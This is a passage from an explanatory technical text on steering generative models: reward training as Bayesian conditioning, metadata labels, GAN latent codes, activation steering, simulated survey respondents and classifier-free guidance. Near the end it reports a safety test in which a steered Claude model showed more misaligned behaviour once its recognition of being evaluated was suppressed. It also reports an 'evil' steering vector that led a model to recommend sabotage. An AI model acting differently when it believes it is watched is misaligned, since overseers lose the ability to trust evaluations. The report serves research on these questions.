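This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood. For example, if the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, p* is exactly the original distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. The result was already known in research that treats control as inference, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory.

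Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's outputs meet a condition, and the reward is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). With β = 0.5 that factor is about 7.4, and the new probability is

0.1 × 7.4 / (0.1 × 7.4 + 0.9) ≈ 0.45

With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and more than 99.9 per cent of outputs meet the condition. The outputs that meet it keep their relative probabilities, as they do under ideal conditioning. However, a condition that only one output in a million met originally would hold for just 2 per cent of outputs at β = 0.1. An output with zero probability under the original model would stay at zero whatever the reward.

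With a graded reward, by contrast, p* concentrates on the few highest-scoring texts as β shrinks, instead of spreading over all acceptable ones, and the model approaches the collapse that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

The derivation assumes that training reaches the optimum, but it might not. The network may be unable to represent p*. It also learns from its own samples, so if almost none meet the condition, there is almost no reward to learn from. The reward is usually a flawed proxy for what people want, and training can exploit the flaws. The reward also does not determine what the model should infer about situations outside its training cases.

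The penalty may matter less in practice than in the derivation. Hubinger and colleagues report that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. At the same distance, the penalty raised the measured reward but not the true one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training. The formula describes the target of this kind of training well, but a particular trained model may not have the distribution p*.

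### Labels learned during training

A developer can also build the condition into the training data from the start. In the story archive, a program could check every story and put a special token in front of the 700 without violence. Unlike the sentence in the prompt, this token would precede every story that met the condition and no others, so continuing from it would mean sampling from p(x|c). A model that writes from left to right could then use a fact about the whole text from the beginning. But someone has to choose the condition before training and judge a very large number of texts against it.

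In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) labeled texts by their source, which took almost no effort. They trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text, starting each sequence with a control code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or an individual Reddit forum. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene after the code "Horror" and a satisfied customer's review after the code "Reviews". Adding a rating of 5.0 to the "Reviews" code produced praise, and adding a rating of 1.0 produced complaints.

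Some of the training texts were preceded by their web addresses, so users could also prompt the model with invented addresses. Keskar and colleagues wrote a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. For 2007 the model wrote about Bush and Blair, for 2014 about Obama and Cameron, and for 2018 about Trump and May. The 2007 address was dated September, but Blair had left office that June, so the article was plausible but wrong. These examples were selected, so we can't tell from them how often the codes work.

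With Bayes' rule, the same model can also estimate which source a text came from. Keskar and colleagues gave every source the same prior probability, because the true proportions favoured the largest sources too much. The results were fragile. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." replaced a conspiracy forum with a forum for simple explanations among the top three sources. Keskar and colleagues warn that the method measures how a source writes and can't be used to judge whether a claim is true.

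Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled text by quality instead of source in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They used an automatic score to mark each sentence or line of code as good or bad, and trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens of this labelled data. The three separate tasks were avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and following a style guide for Python code. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" tag.

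With tags, a model can learn from bad text without imitating it. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with tags. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with tags from the start and 0.0018 when Korbak and colleagues introduced feedback halfway through training. Removing the bad text from the training data also worked, and it beat the tags on Python style. On two of the three tasks, though, filtering moved the model's predictions furthest from those of a much stronger model, which the researchers used as a rough sign of lost ability.

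The tagged models still produced bad output when another language model searched for prompts to provoke it, and the search was still becoming more successful after ten rounds. The same classifier assigned the tags and scored the outputs, so the toxicity result shows only that the models learned to produce text that this classifier scored as less toxic.

More recent experiments have used labels mainly to make training more efficient. Gao and colleagues, whose model responded to invented quiz sites, tried several kinds of header. Except where stated, the models in the table that were trained with headers received plain text for the last 10 per cent of training. The scores are averages over ten tests, with no header in the question.

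| Header on the training texts | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Web domain | 56.7 |
| Web domain, with no plain text at the end | 50.3 |
| Full web address | 56.8 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| A random string for each domain | 56.7 |
| A short topic written by another model | 56.6 |

A model trained without headers needed 240 billion tokens to reach a score of 56.7, while the model trained with web domains as headers needed 160 billion. Random strings worked just as well as domains, so the benefit can't depend on the meaning of a name like "wikipedia". It seems to be enough for the header to show which documents belong together. The model trained only on text with headers did badly without one, because a missing header was itself an out-of-distribution condition.

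Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that quality scores can speed up training, and that the scores in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* had failed to do so because they were too coarse. With three levels of quality, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 46.6 on nine tests, about the same as a model without labels (46.7). With a scale ten times finer, the average rose to 47.3, and the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the unlabelled model trained on 100 billion. Using web addresses as labels instead gave an average of 47.7. Supplying both kinds of label helped early in training, but the advantage had disappeared by the end.

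Training with labels can also make a model perform worse when the labels are absent. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial texts generated from known grammars. When the prompt was short, models trained with labels were less accurate at inferring the hidden features of the text than models trained without them. This is likely because labels usually supply that information during training, so the model learns less about how to infer it from a few words.

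### Labels for reliable sources

A label for reliable text would be more useful than one for polite text. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that source labels would help with this, but they didn't test the idea, and the later evidence is mixed.

Gao and colleagues obtained a higher score with a trivia site's address, possibly just because text from trivia sites resembles the test questions. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the model treated the site as trustworthy.

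In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) removed any such resemblance by using random strings as source labels. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about famous people whose names they had replaced with aliases. Separate training texts, each beginning with one of two random strings, linked the aliases to names. Links that followed the first string always agreed with the answers to the questions, and links that followed the second never did.

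The model then trained on new links with both strings, this time without any questions. When the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on links that followed the reliable string. The effect was small, but it held over 20 repetitions and was stronger in larger models. The model had learned to absorb more from a source that had been useful before, even though nobody had trained it to.

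One control complicates this result. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on links that followed a third, entirely new string than on links that followed the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain why. The experiment also tested what a model learns from labelled text during training, not what it writes after a label in a prompt.

*Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) examined labels in the prompts of systems that search for relevant passages and give them to a language model along with the question. The models ignored source names when judging reliability, even when the prompt told them to use the names. The paper's hypothesis is that names like ESPN appear throughout the training data, but predicting the next token never required judging how far to trust them. The paper also predicts that changing this behaviour would require fine-tuning.

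These results suggest that a reliability label can work if the texts it marks are more accurate and training pushes the model to learn the difference. Adding the name of a respected source to a prompt is a much weaker intervention. A label also can't be more reliable than whoever assigned it, so a model trained on such labels would reproduce the labeller's mistakes.

### Well-defined conditions that remain out of reach

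Sometimes nobody can sample from p(x|c) in practice, even though the condition is clear. For example, a condition might require the output to begin with the two prime factors of a given 617-digit number, each about 309 digits long. Only one pair is correct, and a computer can check a proposed pair almost instantly by multiplying.

There are more than 10³⁰⁰ primes of the right length, so rejection sampling from a model that guesses would never finish. Sequential Monte Carlo doesn't help, because we know of no quick way to check whether the first few digits of a guess are right. Reward training also fails, because the model would almost certainly never produce a correct answer to reward.

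Labelled examples of factoring are easy to make in any quantity. A program can choose two primes, multiply them, and write the product followed by the primes. But a network trained on these examples would have to learn a fast way to factor large numbers, and no such method is publicly known for ordinary computers. If the text gave the primes first, the network would only have to learn multiplication.

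## Control through latent codes and internal activations

Prompts, filters and labels work on readable text. A developer with full access to a model can also control it by setting numbers that have no obvious meaning, such as an image generator's latent code or a language model's activations. The effects are easiest to see in images.

### From latent code to image

Many image generators come from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other. The generator takes a latent code, often a list of 100 to 512 random numbers, and computes an image from it. The discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. In the basic design, the same code always produces the same image, so a different image requires a new code.

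Nobody decides in advance what each number in the code will control. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, looked for directions in the space of codes that correspond to simple edits, such as zooming in. They generated an image from a random code z and enlarged it by ordinary cropping and resizing. They then adjusted a vector w until the generator g produced nearly the same enlarged image from the code z + αw:

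w* = argmin_w E[ distance( g(z + αw), edit(g(z), α) ) ]

Here α sets the size of the edit. Averaging over thousands of random codes gives a single direction for zooming in on images in general. The same procedure gave directions for brightness, colour and position without labelled photographs.

These directions work only within limits. In BigGAN, a generator trained on photographs in 1,000 categories, a Persian cat stopped growing before it reached the requested size. The colour direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red.

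Jahanian and colleagues suspected that the training photographs limited how far a step in latent space could change an image, since sports cars come in many colours and nearly all fire engines are red. They compared how much a property varied within a category's photographs with how far a step could move it. Laptops, which people photograph at many sizes, could change size more than robins. Across 100 categories, the correlation between the two was 0.59 for brightness, 0.37 for zoom, 0.39 for vertical position and 0.28 for horizontal position. When a small network chose a new direction at every step, so that the path could curve, the correlations were between 0.49 and 0.60. These results support the idea, but even a correlation of 0.60 accounts for only about a third of the differences between categories.

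The variety in the training data doesn't strictly limit what a generator can produce. StyleGAN could produce green faces, although its training data contained none. Adding shifted and resized copies of the training images extended the range of movement for a generator of handwritten digits, but the same approach failed on small colour photographs.

Truncation is a simpler control that keeps codes near the centre of the Gaussian distribution, for example by redrawing every number beyond a cut-off. Numbers far from zero are rare in training, so the generator gets little training on them. A tight cut-off usually gives cleaner but less varied images. Jahanian and colleagues used the loosest setting when they compared generated images with the training data, because they needed the full variety. For some other measurements, they tightened it to 0.5 so that an automatic detector could recognise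 the objects.

### Choosing codes that meet a condition

Truncation controls how typical an image is, but it can't ask for a baby or a winter landscape. *Generative Visual Prompt* describes a method called PromptGen for conditions of this kind. It starts from any program that can score an image, and defines a distribution over codes:

p(z|c) = p(z) · exp(−E(g(z))) / Z

The energy E is a penalty that is low for images that fit the condition. The target distribution has the same form as in reward training with a KL penalty, with −E in place of r/β and latent codes in place of texts. To generate images of babies, for example, one can set E to minus the log of the probability that a classifier gives to "baby". For text conditions, PromptGen uses CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a caption.

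The formula doesn't provide a way to draw samples, so PromptGen trains a second network f that turns random noise ε into suitable codes. At each training step, the program draws some noise, computes the code z = f(ε) and the image g(z), and adjusts f to reduce

−log |det(∂f/∂ε)| − log p(z) + E(g(z))

The last term favours images that meet the condition, and the middle term favours codes that were common when the generator was trained. The first term rewards f for spreading its codes out. Without it, f could map all noise to the single best code, much as reward training without a penalty converges on a single text. Once f is trained, generating an image takes one pass through f and g and no longer requires the scoring program.

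Given a face generator and the description "a photo of a baby", PromptGen produced varied images of babies. A competing method that changed the generator's weights produced adults with babyish features. PromptGen can also balance the proportions of different groups. For combinations of age and gender, the divergence from an even split was 0.279 with the original generator and 0.0006 with PromptGen. But the condition and the measurement both relied on classifiers trained on the same celebrity photographs, so the score may not reflect some of their mistakes.

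The scoring program can also add its own associations. When the description asked for a face without makeup, PromptGen produced more women's faces, plausibly because the captions CLIP learned from mention the absence of makeup mainly when describing women. Applying a second condition to the first one's output corrected this. With PromptGen, BigGAN also produced images that fitted complex descriptions unlike anything in its training data, but the images seemed to have little variety.

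### Ordinary codes and strange images

A generator can produce images that are even further from its training data. In *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019) took generators trained on small photographs, house numbers or coloured digits and tried to make them reproduce 128 unrelated images, including faces, shoes and handwritten characters. For each target image, a program started with a random latent code and adjusted it step by step to make the generated image more like the target.

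The search worked well for the generator trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. With 512 numbers in the code, the typical error was about 6 per cent of a pixel's range from darkest to brightest. The search failed for the generator trained on coloured digits, where the error was about 21 per cent. Generators trained on more varied data made more accurate copies of unrelated images, which fits the finding about laptops and robins.

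The search found such images without using extreme codes, because it included a penalty that kept the codes' mean, spread and other summary statistics close to those of ordinary random codes. In 99 to 100 per cent of cases, the resulting codes passed a standard statistical test for having come from the right distribution. One weakness of the test is that it ignores the order of the numbers in a code. Shuffling them would leave the test result unchanged but could produce a completely different image.

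Giving the generator a label didn't prevent the strange images either. Pasquini and colleagues repeated the search with generators that also took a category label as input, and fixed the label beforehand. The program still found a code for every target under every label, although the copies were less accurate. A generator given the label "truck" could therefore produce a face. Random sampling would almost never find these codes, so the label may still work well in normal use.

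### Soft prompts

A language model also turns its input into vectors first. It has a table with one vector for each token, and a normal prompt can only select vectors from that table. With a soft prompt, a developer puts a few extra vectors, which can take any value, in front of the text and adjusts them by gradient descent until the model does well on some task. The model's weights don't change.

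The tokens nearest to a soft prompt's vectors need not describe the task, because training optimizes the vectors only for their effect on the output. That effect can depend on small differences that are lost when each vector is replaced with its nearest token.

### Steering a language model

Activation steering acts later in the computation. A transformer processes text through a series of layers, and at each token it carries a vector of activations from one layer to the next. Each layer adds something to this vector, and steering adds something more. The usual way to find what to add is to compare two sets of examples:

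1. Collect texts that have the desired property and texts that lack it, such as answers that match a certain personality and answers that don't.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the activations at the last token in one chosen layer.
3. Average each set, and subtract the second average from the first to get the direction d.
4. While the model generates text, replace the activation v in that layer with v + m·d, where m is the strength.

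Suppose there were only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for polite texts and (1, 2) for rude ones. The direction would be the difference, (2, −1), and steering with m = 0.5 would add half of it, changing (1, 1) to (2, 0.5). A negative m would push towards rudeness. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to individual texts, but the direction still includes any other consistent difference between the two groups. If the polite texts were also longer, the direction would partly represent length.

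A persona vector is a direction in a model's activation space that corresponds to a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method by Chen and colleagues that automatically finds the contrasting activations from only a written description of the trait. Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait, for instance when fine-tuning has introduced it by accident. Developers can also monitor a model by measuring how far its activations point along the vector. Later work built ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality dimension, and combined them by addition. Anthropic's direction for how far a model is acting as an AI assistant concerns the whole character rather than a single trait.

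Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, give an example of steering a small Llama model with a vector for "evil". When asked how to get ahead in a career, the model normally recommended clear goals, new skills and a good network. With the vector added, it advised against wasting time on mediocre people and recommended sabotage.

Stronger steering has a larger effect only within a certain range. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards five personalities and measured how often its yes-or-no answers matched each one. The effect grew steadily up to a strength of about 3 for three of the personalities and about 1.5 for the other two. Beyond that, the match rate drifted towards 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, even when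 the prompt contained many examples.

Steering also worked only in one layer or a few neighbouring ones, and it had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini. Vectors computed from longer prompts containing several examples had a weaker effect than vectors of the same magnitude computed from a single question, which Bigelow and colleagues couldn't explain.

### Straight lines and curves

Steering may fail partly because it moves activations in a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which steering made text less fluent and less varied, with unpredictable side effects. They tested their explanation on questions with ordered answers, such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

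Averaging the activations for all questions with the same answer gave seven points, one for each day of the week. The points formed a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. The model's output probabilities also formed a loop, because most of the probability not assigned to the correct day went to the days next to it. Months also formed loops, while letters and ages lay along open curves.

Wurgaft and colleagues then checked whether answers with similar activations also had similar output probabilities. They measured the distance between activations both along the fitted curve and in a straight line, and correlated each with the distance between output probabilities.

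| Answers | Distance along the curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Next, they moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or along a straight line. Along the curve, the most probable answer changed in order, for instance from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle an unrelated token was sometimes more probable than any day. On a circle, a straight line between two opposite points passes through the centre, which is equally far from every day. Ordinary questions don't produce activations there.

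A reverse version of the experiment used optimisation to search for activations that would give natural output probabilities at every step. The resulting path followed the curve, which makes it less likely that the good results came from an accident of how the curve was fitted.

Jahanian and colleagues found that straight paths through latent codes worked about as well as curved ones. The results may differ because a Gaussian distribution spreads codes in every direction, whereas the activations for days of the week stay close to a thin loop. Steering along a curve also requires a set of values with a known structure and many questions for each value, which is easy to arrange for weekdays but harder for a trait like honesty.

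### Steering as a change of prior

Straight-line steering still has regular effects when the steps are small, and Bigelow and colleagues proposed a formula for them. They treat the model as choosing between a concept c, such as a certain personality, and its absence c′. Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of log-odds:

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior, and the second is the evidence in the context x. If a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, adding m·d raises the log-odds by the same amount whatever the context contains. Bigelow and colleagues therefore count steering as a change of prior. Examples in the prompt add evidence, but each new example adds less than the one before. With N examples, all of which match the personality, the log-odds are

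a·m + b + γ · N^(1−α)

where b is the original prior, a measures the effect of steering, and γ and α describe how the evidence grows. The probability of a matching answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)).

With invented values of b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the formula becomes 2m − 6 + √N. The probabilities of a matching answer are then as follows.

| | No steering | Steering with m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
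| No examples | 0.2% | 12% |
| 16 examples | 12% | 88% |

Neither method achieves much alone, but together they make the personality the model's usual behaviour. The formula also predicts where the balance tips, which is where the log-odds equal zero:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the invented case, this takes 36 examples without steering, 16 with m = 1 and 4 with m = 2. Steering against the personality with m = −1 raises the number to 64. Near the tipping point, a small change in either control can have a large effect on behaviour, which matters to a developer who wants to prevent a harmful personality from appearing.

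To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues used 1,000 questions for each personality, each asking whether a statement was something the model would say. They combined 29 steering strengths with 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, and averaged each result over 100 random sets of examples. They then fitted the four constants while leaving out some neighbouring strengths, and predicted the results for those. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities and at 0.97 with the actual tipping points.

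The formula did about as well on two other models of similar size and on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for personality traits that the model already tended to express. These figures are all averages over many prompts, in the range where steering works. Most of the steering strengths left out of the fitting also lay between strengths that the researchers had included. Predicting a single answer, or the effect of much stronger steering, would be a harder test.

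The results support adding the effects of examples and steering more clearly than they support calling the steering effect a prior. In the invented case, the first 16 examples add 4 to the log-odds and another 16 add only about 1.7. Steering with m = 2 adds 4 regardless of how many examples came before, so it doesn't act like a batch of extra examples. But this doesn't establish that it acts as a prior, because a single piece of independent evidence, such as a header at the top of the page, could also add a fixed amount.

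### Is steering a form of conditioning?

Changing a prior isn't quite the same as conditioning. If a model produces a certain personality 0.2 per cent of the time, conditioning on that personality would raise the figure to 100 per cent. Steering with m = 2 in the invented case raises it to 12 per cent, a mixture of the two behaviours. According to the formula, a larger m would bring the mixture closer to full conditioning, but in practice strong steering reduces the answers to guesses before it reaches that limit.

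Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered model is almost certainly in a state that no text could have produced. The number of possible prompts up to a given length is finite, and each prompt produces one activation vector at its last token, so these vectors are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of them has probability zero of landing exactly on another.

The proof treats the squared distance between a steered state and the state that another prompt produces as a function of the model's weights. For common transformer designs, this function is smooth enough that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero. Someone could design a steering vector that forces a match at one token, but the states at the next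 token would then almost certainly differ.

The theorem covers only exact matches between steered and natural states, so it would apply equally to a steering vector a billion times shorter than usual, which would have no noticeable effect. It also does not account for computer rounding. Nor does it address whether steered states are close to natural ones in any useful sense, which Mishra and colleagues leave for later work.

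Their experiments provide some evidence on this, though only for three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. A program that can recover a prompt from its normal activations tried every token in the vocabulary and found no match for the steered activations, even at the first position. When it chose the nearest tokens instead, it usually recovered the original prompt, and the model then answered as if it had not been steered. As with soft prompts, the nearest text did not describe the vector's effect.

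Mishra and colleagues also tried to imitate steering with up to 64 examples in the prompt. At 32 to 64 examples, the model's behaviour began to resemble its steered behaviour, but its activations had moved further from the steered ones. Trained soft prompts also did not reproduce the steered activations. Mishra and colleagues conclude that examples and steering work through different mechanisms, contrary to the unified account of Bigelow and colleagues.

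The two findings are compatible if the unified account describes only the outputs. The definition of conditioning also concerns only outputs, so steering would count as conditioning if it made texts that meet the condition more probable and kept their relative probabilities unchanged. The experiment with personalities can't show whether steering does this, because with only two possible answers, any change in their probabilities can be written as a Bayesian update. The experiment with weekdays comes closer to testing it, since it compared whole sets of probabilities with those the model produces naturally. Steering along the curve matched those natural probabilities much better than steering in a straight line did.

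Mishra and colleagues cite a safety test in which Anthropic steered Claude 4.5 to suppress signs that it recognised an evaluation. The model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests without steering, but unsafe behaviour increased when it was steered, and one steering vector led to misaligned behaviour in 8 per cent of cases. A prompt can't easily create this condition, because telling the model that it isn't being tested may not stop it from treating the conversation as a test. But the steered behaviour could come from an internal state that no real conversation would produce, so the 8 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how often users would see misaligned behaviour.

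Steering can also reveal an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a small image generator on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for small blue ones, which it had never seen. With ordinary inputs, some training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others failed. When they added the internal component for "blue" directly, every run could produce small blue circles after about 6,000 steps.

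In a test with celebrity photographs, the training data included no women with hats. Ordinary inputs still hadn't produced one after 2 million training steps, but internal interventions did. Park and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to combine two properties before it learns to connect the usual input to that ability. As evidence, they took the input-processing part of the final circle generator and put it into an earlier version. Ordinary inputs then started to work at about the same point in training as the interventions.

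Park and colleagues also got small blue circles from the circle generator without an internal intervention. They exaggerated the colour in the input, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). This worked as early in training as adding the component for "blue" did. An input could therefore elicit the ability, but it had to specify a stronger blue than the researchers wanted.

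## What conditioning keeps from the training data and what it distorts

Exact conditioning keeps the acceptable outputs in their original proportions. This ratio property has a short proof. If an output x meets the condition c, then "x and c" is the same event as x, so p(x, c) = p(x). The definition of conditional probability becomes

p(x|c) = p(x) / p(c)

The same holds for any other output y that meets the condition. Dividing one equation by the other cancels p(c):

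p(x|c) / p(y|c) = p(x) / p(y)

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 recipes, of which 150 are Indian and 200 are vegetarian. Of the vegetarian recipes, 120 are Indian and 10 give a wrong cooking time. A model that matched the archive's distribution and conditioned exactly on "vegetarian" would keep much of what users want. The quantities and steps would fit together as they do in real recipes. If the archive had four vegetarian soups for every vegetarian pie, the output would have the same ratio.

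The model would also reproduce patterns in the archive that nobody asked for. Sixty per cent of its recipes would be Indian, up from 15 per cent without the condition, because most of the archive's vegetarian recipes are Indian. Five per cent would give a wrong cooking time, because the archive's vegetarian recipes contain mistakes too. The recipes would be about as good as those in the archive, even if better ones are possible. Models reproduce stereotypes in the same way. If 95 per cent of the nurses in a collection of stories are women, 95 per cent of the nurses in the model's stories will be too, whatever the proportion in real hospitals.

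Users can add more conditions, such as a correct cooking time, but they have to think of each one and need a way to check it.

### Simulated survey respondents

Opinion surveys are a good test of how closely real models follow this rule because they record how a known group of people answered. Researchers describe a person to a language model, ask it a survey question, and compare its answers with those of real people who fit the description. A mismatch can come from poor conditioning, but also from training data that misrepresents the group.

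Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced a version of this method called silicon sampling. It corrects for the fact that people who write on the internet aren't a representative sample of voters. Suppose that 60 per cent of city residents and 30 per cent of rural residents support a candidate, and that a model has learned both figures correctly. If 70 per cent of the writers in its training data live in cities, the model will put overall support at 51 per cent. In a country where only 40 per cent of people live in cities, the right figure is 42 per cent. Silicon sampling takes the descriptions b from a representative survey and uses the model only for the votes:

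p(vote) = Σ_b p(vote | b) · p(b)

Argyle and colleagues wrote a first-person description of each participant in a large US election survey and had GPT-3 complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for", changing the year as needed. The table shows support for the Republican candidate.

| Election | GPT-3 | Survey participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% |

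GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, so it couldn't have memorised the 2020 election result. Its predictions matched 85 to 89 per cent of individual votes, but the descriptions it was given included each person's party and ideology, which make most votes easy to guess. It matched 97 per cent of votes for strong partisans but only 53 to 62 per cent for people with no party leaning, where random guessing would match about 50 per cent.

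In another test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe each party's supporters. Given the description of a strong Republican, it called Democrats socialist, communist and atheist. Given that of a strong Democrat, it called Republicans racist and misogynist. Human judges thought people had written 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's lists and 61.7 per cent of the real ones. Argyle and colleagues conclude that a model has many biases rather than one, and that a suitable description selects the bias of a particular group. You would expect this from the ratio property, since conditioning on a group keeps its prejudices along with everything else that makes the lists realistic.

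### Accurate averages, narrow spread

A model can get a group's average right and still misrepresent the group. If half the people answer 2 on a five-point scale and half answer 4, a model that always answers 3 matches the average but shows none of the disagreement.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, checked averages and spread separately in four public datasets. In the largest set of comparable questions from a single project, the Megastudy, GPT-4.1's average answers to 133 questions correlated at 0.77 with people's averages. The spread was less accurate. The table gives the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers, for the median question.

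| Dataset | Model | Spread relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 0.63 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.58 |
| SocSci210 | A Qwen model fine-tuned on other studies | 0.49 |
| Argyle and colleagues' election data | GPT-3 | 0.99 |

Some of this narrowing comes from a setting called temperature. Before sampling, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.7, which Argyle and colleagues used, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 2.7 times as probable. At zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, so if 70 per cent of people with a certain profile would say yes, every simulated person with that profile says yes.

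The Megastudy and SocSci210 figures come from predictions at temperature zero, so they don't measure how spread out the models' probabilities were. The GPT-3 figure covers only four questions. This table alone is therefore not enough to conclude that older models are better at simulating disagreement.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ruled out memorisation by registering their predictions before the survey. They described 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area to GPT-4.1, including each person's answers to 258 earlier questions, and had it answer 22 new ones. They then compared its answers with those of 1,161 residents in the next survey.

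The model ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, and was typically off by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was much worse at predicting which questions would divide people, with a correlation of 0.31. The average variance of its answers was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the residents. Sampling noise in the survey can't explain these errors, because two random halves of the residents agreed closely on both rankings (0.98 for averages and 0.92 for variance). The temperature of 0.3 probably accounts for part of the model's lower variance.

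GPT-4.1 was good at predicting how city and county residents would differ, but it also predicted differences that didn't exist. It predicted that Black residents would keep their windows open for a much shorter time than White residents, by 0.41 standard deviations. The survey found a small difference of 0.11 in the other direction. Exact conditioning would reproduce a false association if it was in the training data, but a network can also introduce one, and we can't tell from this experiment which happened.

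Giving the model more information about each person helps only a little. In the Megastudy, Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 explained 0.1 per cent of the variation around each question's average with no description of the person, 2.2 per cent with demographic facts and 4.4 per cent with a full record of earlier surveys. A simple regression on the same records explained 9.0 per cent. The regression had the advantage of training on other people's answers to the same questions, but its result shows that the records contained useful information that GPT-4.1 missed. In all four datasets, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model.

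Fine-tuning can bring the spread of a model's answers closer to the human spread but make its average answers less accurate. When researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers, its spread in the Megastudy rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human figure, but the typical gap between its average answers and the human averages grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. Bafna and colleagues had better results with models fine-tuned on earlier Baltimore surveys. These models ranked the new questions by variance more accurately, though they still underestimated how much people disagreed.

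Other studies also find differences between simulated and human responses. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished 2010 experiment on how Koreans buy instant noodles. The models reproduced many of the differences between experimental conditions. But for the number of packets people bought, no model came closer to the human distribution than a baseline that used the pooled human answers for every condition. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work in which simulated philosophers' views on different questions were too strongly correlated. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), samples from a more recent model, GPT 5.4, also differed meaningfully from human ones.

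The models still respond to the condition. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a European survey in which naming the country raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. A description moves the average in roughly the right direction, but researchers can't rely on it to reproduce the range of opinion within a group.

### Guidance exaggerates the condition

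Image generators often distort the conditional distribution on purpose. Most text-to-image systems use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. At each step, the network estimates the score, the direction of change that would make the image more probable at the current noise level. When the condition is a caption, the network can estimate the score with or without it.

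Classifier-free guidance uses both estimates and exaggerates the difference between them:

guided score = score without caption + γ · (score with caption − score without caption)

A weight of γ = 1 gives ordinary conditional sampling. Larger weights push each step further towards whatever distinguishes images with this caption from images in general. The usual explanation is that guidance samples from a tilted distribution:

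p_γ(x|c) ∝ p(x) · p(c|x)^γ

For example, take two images that are equally likely without a caption, and suppose the caption fits the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. Exact conditioning produces the first image 80 per cent of the time. With γ = 3, its share becomes

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 ≈ 98.5%

The second image still fits the caption sometimes, but guidance almost never produces it. Guidance therefore favours clear examples of a caption over borderline ones. This distortion arises because a caption fits some images only with some probability. If every image either certainly met the condition or certainly failed it, the tilted distribution would be the same as the exact one, because 1 and 0 don't change when raised to a power.

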